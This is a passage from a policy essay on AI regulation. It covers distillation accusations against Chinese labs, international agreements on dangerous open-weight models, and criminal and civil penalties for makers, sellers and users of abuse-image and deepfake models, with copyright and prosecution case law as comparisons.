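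The accused laboratories have said little. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment on Kratsios's claims. DeepSeek, which OpenAI had accused in early 2025, told reviewers for the journal *Nature* that it had not deliberately trained its R1 model on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in its training data might contain some. This defence is plausible because the web contains so much chatbot text. For the same reason, a resemblance between two models' answers is weak evidence of a deliberate campaign. Account records are better evidence, but the American companies hold them, and outsiders have mostly been unable to check the companies' claims.

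The dates also limit how much Fable 5 could have contributed to K3. The public could use Fable 5 for about three days in June and two weeks in July before K3 launched. That was enough time to collect answers for the last stage of training, but not to build a model of 2.8 trillion weights from scratch. Moonshot may have distilled other American models for much longer. Distillation could therefore have improved K3 without explaining most of its ability.

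Despite the accusations, there is some agreement about which distillation is acceptable. Kratsios accepts that some of it is legitimate and objects to covert theft. Nvidia and the other signatories of the July letter defend distillation as an ordinary technique, but agree that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models deserve a targeted legal response. A law could therefore forbid fraudulent accounts and false identities without forbidding people to train one model on another's answers. An American court could enforce that law against brokers who resell access in the United States, but would have much more trouble collecting damages in China.

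Punishing distillation doesn't remove the resulting model. If the government proved its case against Moonshot, K3 would still be just as available and capable.

### When governments have reason to agree

Governments cooperate against abuse images and counterfeit money even when they distrust one another, because few have an official interest in allowing either. Encryption was different because each government wanted to read foreign messages but also to keep its own banks safe.

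Models made to produce abuse images are the easiest subject for an international agreement, and existing police cooperation could cover them. Models that could help someone make biological weapons come next. A pathogen designed with a Chinese model could kill people in China, so Beijing has its own reason to keep such a model private. An agreement on models that can hack would be much harder to reach, because many governments hack and would hesitate to give up the tools.

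An agreement not to publish models with certain dangerous abilities would be easier to check than most arms agreements, because the United States and China could each download and test every model published in the other country. They would need inspectors in each other's data centres only if the agreement also covered unpublished models. The two sides would have to agree on the tests, and sharing detailed tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons could itself spread dangerous knowledge.

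The number of countries in an agreement also matters, because a single country that publishes a dangerous model can undo the restraint of all the others. If each country has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 81 percent for two countries and 35 percent for ten. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore be a sensible start, since their laboratories train most of the models near the frontier. Its protection would be temporary, because developers elsewhere would catch up.

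Chinese developers have already accepted some restraint without a treaty. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, and DeepSeek placed conditions on its most capable weights. A company can drop such voluntary steps when a competitor gets ahead, but they make it hard to argue that Chinese laboratories will publish any model regardless of the risk.

Countries without frontier laboratories may object more strongly than China. Just Security argues that most governments and universities will never be able to train such models from scratch, and that many can't afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. They will adapt open models to their own languages and laws. Meyers and his co-authors ask what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* is about the same problem.

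After the June order, a bank in São Paulo that had built a service on Fable 5 lost it without warning on a Friday evening because of a dispute between an American company and its government, while a bank that ran a Kimi model on its own server lost nothing. American officials who want other countries to give up open weights are asking them to accept the risk of losing services this way.

Free weights don't make a country fully independent either. Sharma worries about the dependence that Chinese models create abroad. Nobody can take away a downloaded model, but it soon falls behind newer ones, and a country that has built its public services around one family of models will want the next version. Moonshot or the Chinese government could then decide to stop the releases.

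An agreement would be easier for these countries to accept if it covered only open-weight models that fail a test for specific dangers. They would also want reliable access to hosted versions of the models they could no longer download. After June, an American promise of such access would be hard to believe unless Congress wrote into law the grounds for cutting off foreign users and the notice they would get.

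## Whom should the law punish, and how severely?

The law should punish most severely the people who use a model to hurt someone and those who knowingly sell them the means to do so. Someone who merely has a forbidden model on a computer should usually face no more than an order to delete it. But the people who are easiest to find are often not the most guilty, because developers announce their releases and researchers publish under their own names, while someone who makes abuse images at home tries to hide it.

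| Target | Fault to prove | Ease of detection | Fitting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who causes harm with a model | The same as for the crime without AI | Moderate; police work back from the victim | That of the underlying crime, including prison |
| Seller of a harmful service | Knew, or plainly should have known, what customers used it for | Easy; sellers advertise and take payments | Loss of all profits, plus a fine; prison for owners who persist |
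| Large redistributor | Kept supplying a forbidden model after a warning | Easy on public hubs, hard in private channels | Removal and a closed account, then a fine scaled to earnings and downloads |
| Maker of a harmful derivative | Made or adapted it for the forbidden use | The model is often traceable, but its maker may hide behind a username | A fine, or prison if the purpose was grave |
| Original developer | Broke a duty before release, or ignored changes that anyone could foresee | Almost certain | A fine scaled to turnover, and orders to fix or withdraw the model |
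| Mere possessor | Knew what the model was and kept it | Rare, usually after police seize a computer | An order to delete it, then a small fine |

Large redistributors deserve more attention than their personal guilt suggests, because a few accounts supply so many of the copies.

The law should punish possession more harshly when a model's only real use is abuse, or when one copy could help kill a great many people. The second case could follow American law on biological weapons, which allows up to ten years in prison for knowingly possessing a biological agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies. A similar offence for weapons models would spare a vaccine laboratory with a peaceful reason to have one. People who downloaded a model while that was lawful should get time to delete it.

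### The bill for 24 songs

American copyright law is an example of penalties that bear little relation to fault. Of the more than 30,000 people whom record companies sued for sharing files, only two took their cases to a jury. One was Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a mother of four from Minnesota, who was sued over 24 songs. For wilful infringement, the jury could award from $750 to $150,000 per song, or $18,000 to $3.6 million in all.

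| Date | Decision | Total | Per song |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | First jury | $222,000 | $9,250 |
| June 2009 | Second jury | $1.92 million | $80,000 |
| January 2010 | Trial judge's reduction | $54,000 | $2,250 |
| November 2010 | Third jury | $1.5 million | $62,500 |
| July 2011 | Trial judge's reduction | $54,000 | $2,250 |
| September 2012 | Appeals court | $222,000 | $9,250 |

The trial judge, Michael Davis, threw out the first verdict because he had wrongly told the jury that offering songs for download counted as distributing them, even without proof that anyone had downloaded one. He called the second verdict "monstrous and shocking" and cut it to three times the legal minimum. The companies refused the lower sum, which led to a third trial over damages alone. Davis then cut the third award on constitutional grounds.

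The Eighth Circuit restored the original $222,000, which was all the companies still sought. It applied a test from a 1919 Supreme Court case about a railway that had to pay $75 for overcharging passengers by 66 cents. Under that test, a penalty set by statute is unconstitutional only if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". A legislature may match the penalty to the public wrong rather than the victim's loss, and may consider the "numberless opportunities" for committing the offence. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2013, and Thomas-Rasset said she could not pay.

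The courts therefore won't reliably correct a legislature that sets penalties too high. The enormous verdicts also added almost nothing to the penalty a file sharer could expect. If 30 million people shared files, 30,000 settled for $3,500 each, and the two verdicts ended at $222,000 and $675,000, then the settlements averaged $3.50 per file sharer and the verdicts averaged 3 cents. Publicity may have made the verdicts more frightening than a 3-cent penalty, but it also made the record companies look cruel.

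A law on models could easily make the mistake of counting each download as a separate violation. At $53,088 per violation, the figure the FTC quoted to sites that digitally undress people in photographs, a student whose forbidden fine-tuned model was downloaded 1,000 times would owe about $53 million. It would be better to set one penalty for all of the conduct and let the number of downloads raise it up to a fixed limit.

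### The first users in court

Prosecutors have mostly charged people for the images they made, under laws that apply regardless of the model used. In October 2024 an English judge sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison. Nelson had used software with AI features to turn photographs of real children into abuse images, which he sold. He had also encouraged other men to rape children, so his case doesn't show what sentence the images alone would have brought. In early 2025, police made dozens of arrests linked to an online community for AI-generated abuse images (Kamachee and colleagues).

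American law is less settled when the pictures show no real child. Mai and colleagues explain that the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that purely synthetic images are protected speech unless they are obscene or show an identifiable child. Federal prosecutors accused a Wisconsin man, Steven Anderegg, of using the image model Stable Diffusion to make obscene pictures of children. In February 2025 a judge dismissed the charge of possessing them, because an older Supreme Court decision protects the possession of obscene material at home. The government appealed the dismissal, and the charges of making and distributing the pictures went ahead. If Americans can lawfully keep some of these pictures at home, a ban on keeping the model that made them would face a similar challenge.

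Countries differ widely on whom to punish for fake sexual images of adults. In England and Wales, it has been an offence since 6 February 2026 to create such an image without consent, or to ask someone else to create one (*Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*). The ban on asking covers the many people who request these images on a forum instead of using a model themselves. Only magistrates' courts, which handle less serious crimes, can try the offence (Bailie, 2026, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for Northern Ireland's legislature). South Korea allows up to seven years in prison for creating a sexual deepfake and up to three for possessing or watching one.

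In 2025 an Australian court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500, or about US$225,000, for posting sexual deepfakes of prominent women. Thomas-Rasset owed almost the same amount for the songs, though Rotondo had humiliated real people. The Australian penalty seems about right, so the American one looks excessive.

### Services that undress people

Sellers are a better target than most of their customers, because one case can stop thousands of violations. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that made fake nude pictures. By the following June, ten of the sites had closed or become unavailable in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. But customers could still go elsewhere. Mai and colleagues cite a test in which 70 percent of 155 face-swapping services agreed to put a person's face on a nude body.

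Section 99 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a thing for creating fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years. Prosecutors must prove that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that the thing was for that use, but they don't have to prove what the maker intended. This makes it hard for a site that advertises undressing people in photos to rely on a disclaimer. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the offence.

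The offence also covers a teenager who fine-tunes a model at home on a classmate's face, even if nobody else gets the file. But it does not cover someone who only possesses a ready-made tool, so the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) slightly overstates the government's action by describing it as "banning nudification tools".

Makers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. A court would probably look at what an open-weight developer did before release. Kamachee and colleagues contrast two image models from 2022. OpenAI removed explicit pictures from DALL-E 2's training data, kept the model on its own servers and blocked suspicious requests. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on web data that contained explicit images and some child abuse material, then published the weights with a filter that any user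 could switch off. Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence of large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of real people, whereas altered versions of Stable Diffusion became standard tools for making them.

They conclude that developers who skip such precautions foreseeably contribute to the harm. Any developer of image models should know from this history what will happen, so a fine or a civil claim is justified, but not treating the developer like the person who made the pictures. The British offence also probably doesn't cover a general-purpose image model, because a reasonable person would not say that its developer made it for undressing people.

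### When is a model made for abuse?

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a separate offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a thing "made or adapted for use for creating" child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026.

Parliament was right to include possession of AI models built to generate abuse images in the offence, because these models have no lawful users. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who train models on abuse images and sell them at a large profit. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, came across a page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims.

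Under the Act, someone who received the model unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time has a defence. So does someone who possessed or supplied it without knowing, or having cause to suspect, what it was. A host is not liable for a user's upload if it did not know what the file was and removed it promptly after finding out. Company directors who consent to the offence or knowingly allow it are personally guilty, so an owner can't avoid punishment by acting through a company with no assets.

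American states use different tests for liability. Under the "sole intent" test in Texas, a maker can escape liability by pointing to any other purpose. Tennessee punishes people who knowingly make, possess or distribute tools designed for producing child abuse images. Minnesota's law covers services that can digitally undress an identifiable person, whatever the owner intended, but exempts those that require substantial skill from the user. Tennessee's test seems the fairest for an individual who faces prison, while Minnesota's suits a business that can test its own product.

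Mai and colleagues set out several questions that these laws leave to the courts. For example, an investigator may seize a computer that holds an image model but no prompts, pictures or revealing file names. Proof that someone trained the model on abuse images could show its purpose. Current tests for such training make too many mistakes to be used in court, though they work better on small add-on files trained on a few pictures. Another way is to measure what the fine-tuning added. If the original model could not make abuse images and the altered version can, the person who altered it should be held responsible for that new ability.

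Prosecutors could also try to treat the weights as illegal images. British and American guidance already treats data that can be converted into an image as an image, so that offenders can't avoid liability by putting pictures in a zip file. But a model rarely stores its training pictures in a recoverable form. In one experiment that Mai and colleagues cite, researchers tried 350,000 of the most frequently repeated training images and recovered only 109 near copies. The theory would also cover far too many people. Stable Diffusion's training data contained some abuse images, so a court that equated weights with their training pictures might make criminals of everyone who had downloaded the model for ordinary artwork.

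Researchers who want to find these models have almost no legally safe way to test them. Until Britain begins authorising tests, researchers there would have to rely on the Act's defence for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A university team that builds a detector might qualify, but it would have to prove this after being charged. Mai and colleagues note that researchers therefore test their detectors on lawful substitutes, without knowing how well the results carry over to illegal material. The government should let universities and hubs apply for written permission in advance, with conditions on storage and who may see the results.

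### Fines that fit a company

A fixed fine that would ruin a small developer is a minor expense for a large one, so many laws scale fines to turnover. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

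The limit can still be too low to deter. A company with a turnover of €1 billion might expect to gain €50 million by releasing a model before it has finished the required tests, but the largest possible fine would be €30 million. For a hosted model, the Commission's power to order it off the market may be the stronger threat. Britain allows fines of up to 10 percent of global revenue on online platforms, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). At that rate, the same company could be fined up to €100 million.

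A €15 million fine may be several times a very small developer's annual income. The AI Act deals with this partly through procedure. The Commission can fine a developer only for intentional or negligent violations, must consider how serious they were and how long they lasted, and must hear the developer before imposing the fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. An American jury in a copyright case has far less guidance.

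Some duties should carry penalties for managers as well as companies, since shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) reports that Britain's new duty to take down intimate images within 48 hours carries personal criminal liability. Such liability is reasonable for a manager who ignores a clear order, but much less so for an engineer who misjudged a safety test.

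### Two bills with 20-year sentences

In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model became popular in the United States, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to separate American AI from China's. It would have banned importing AI technology developed in China, exporting AI to China, and conducting joint research with China. CoinGeek reports that wilful violators would have faced the Export Control Reform Act's penalties of up to 20 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million, or both. Congress has not passed the bill.

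The offence would depend on where a model came from, and prosecutors would not have to show that it was dangerous or that anyone had misused it. Someone who knowingly broke the ban by downloading a Chinese model to translate menus would risk 20 years in prison, four times the maximum British sentence for supplying a child abuse image generator. Experts told CoinGeek that prosecutors would be unlikely to seek that sentence for a download, but prosecutors could still use the threat of it against a critic.

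In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a superintelligent system. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, individuals who violated or evaded the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the company. Sanders had not released the bill's full text at the time, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

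Such penalties are easier to defend when someone deliberately tries to build a system that could overthrow a government. But the proposed definition also covers any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some current models might already qualify. An open-weight developer's guilt could also depend on a fine-tuning method that someone else invents after the release.

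The corporate death penalty could make companies more dangerous. A developer that discovers during training that its model has crossed the legal limit would risk being dissolved if it told the government, so it might stop running tests that could reveal the problem. Once it had broken the law, it would also have nothing more to lose by continuing. A safer rule would protect developers that stop, secure the weights and report the discovery within a few days, and dissolve only those that hide it or continue.

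### Keeping selective prosecution fair

Any of these laws would leave most offenders unpunished, so someone has to choose whom to prosecute. The Supreme Court considered such a choice in *Wayte v. United States* (1985). About 674,000 young men had failed to register for a possible military draft, and the government had charged about a dozen. It acted only on men who had reported themselves or been reported by others, so most of those it charged openly opposed the draft. The Court allowed this because David Wayte, one of the men charged, had not shown that the government chose him for his protest.

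An agency that waited for reports about forbidden models would probably end up with a similar list. Someone who posts a banned model as a political protest wants people to notice, and researchers describe in print which models they used, while a criminal does neither. A policy written neutrally could therefore still be enforced mainly against critics and scientists. Defendants would also struggle to get evidence of bias, because the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) that people who allege racial bias can't get the prosecutors' records until they show that similar offenders of another race were not prosecuted.

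Published criteria help only if outsiders can check whether the agency follows them, so the agency should also publish how many cases it considered, whom it pursued and why it dropped the rest. Suppose foreign companies make up 20 percent of the large redistributors that meet the criteria, but nine of the agency's first ten cases are against foreign companies. If the agency were choosing at random, at least nine of the ten would be foreign about four times in a million. There might be an innocent explanation, such as more serious violations by the foreign companies, but the agency should have to give it.

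Researchers need a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects people from punishment if they meet stated conditions. Mai and colleagues say legal barriers to testing are one reason so few people study models that make abuse images. A safe harbour could require researchers to register a project, keep the model offline and report dangerous findings privately. A doctoral student could then know before starting that the work was lawful. The rule would not protect someone who publishes a weapons model and calls it research.

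Warnings are the easiest way to protect people who made a mistake. In the draft registration cases, the government wrote to the men and gave them another chance to register before it charged them. Texas requires its attorney general to give a company notice and 60 days to fix a violation of its AI law before suing. A warning works well for a missing licence notice or an employee's forbidden download. It makes no sense for someone who sells a child abuse image generator, and 60 days is far too long to leave a weapons model online. In those cases the agency should be able to have the file taken down at once and decide on punishment later.

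A judge should review an emergency takedown within days, and the agency should have to justify it with evidence. Prosecutors should have to prove that a person knew what the model was for before that person can be sent to prison. Courts also need the power to reduce disproportionate penalties, under a stricter test than the one that left Thomas-Rasset owing $222,000.
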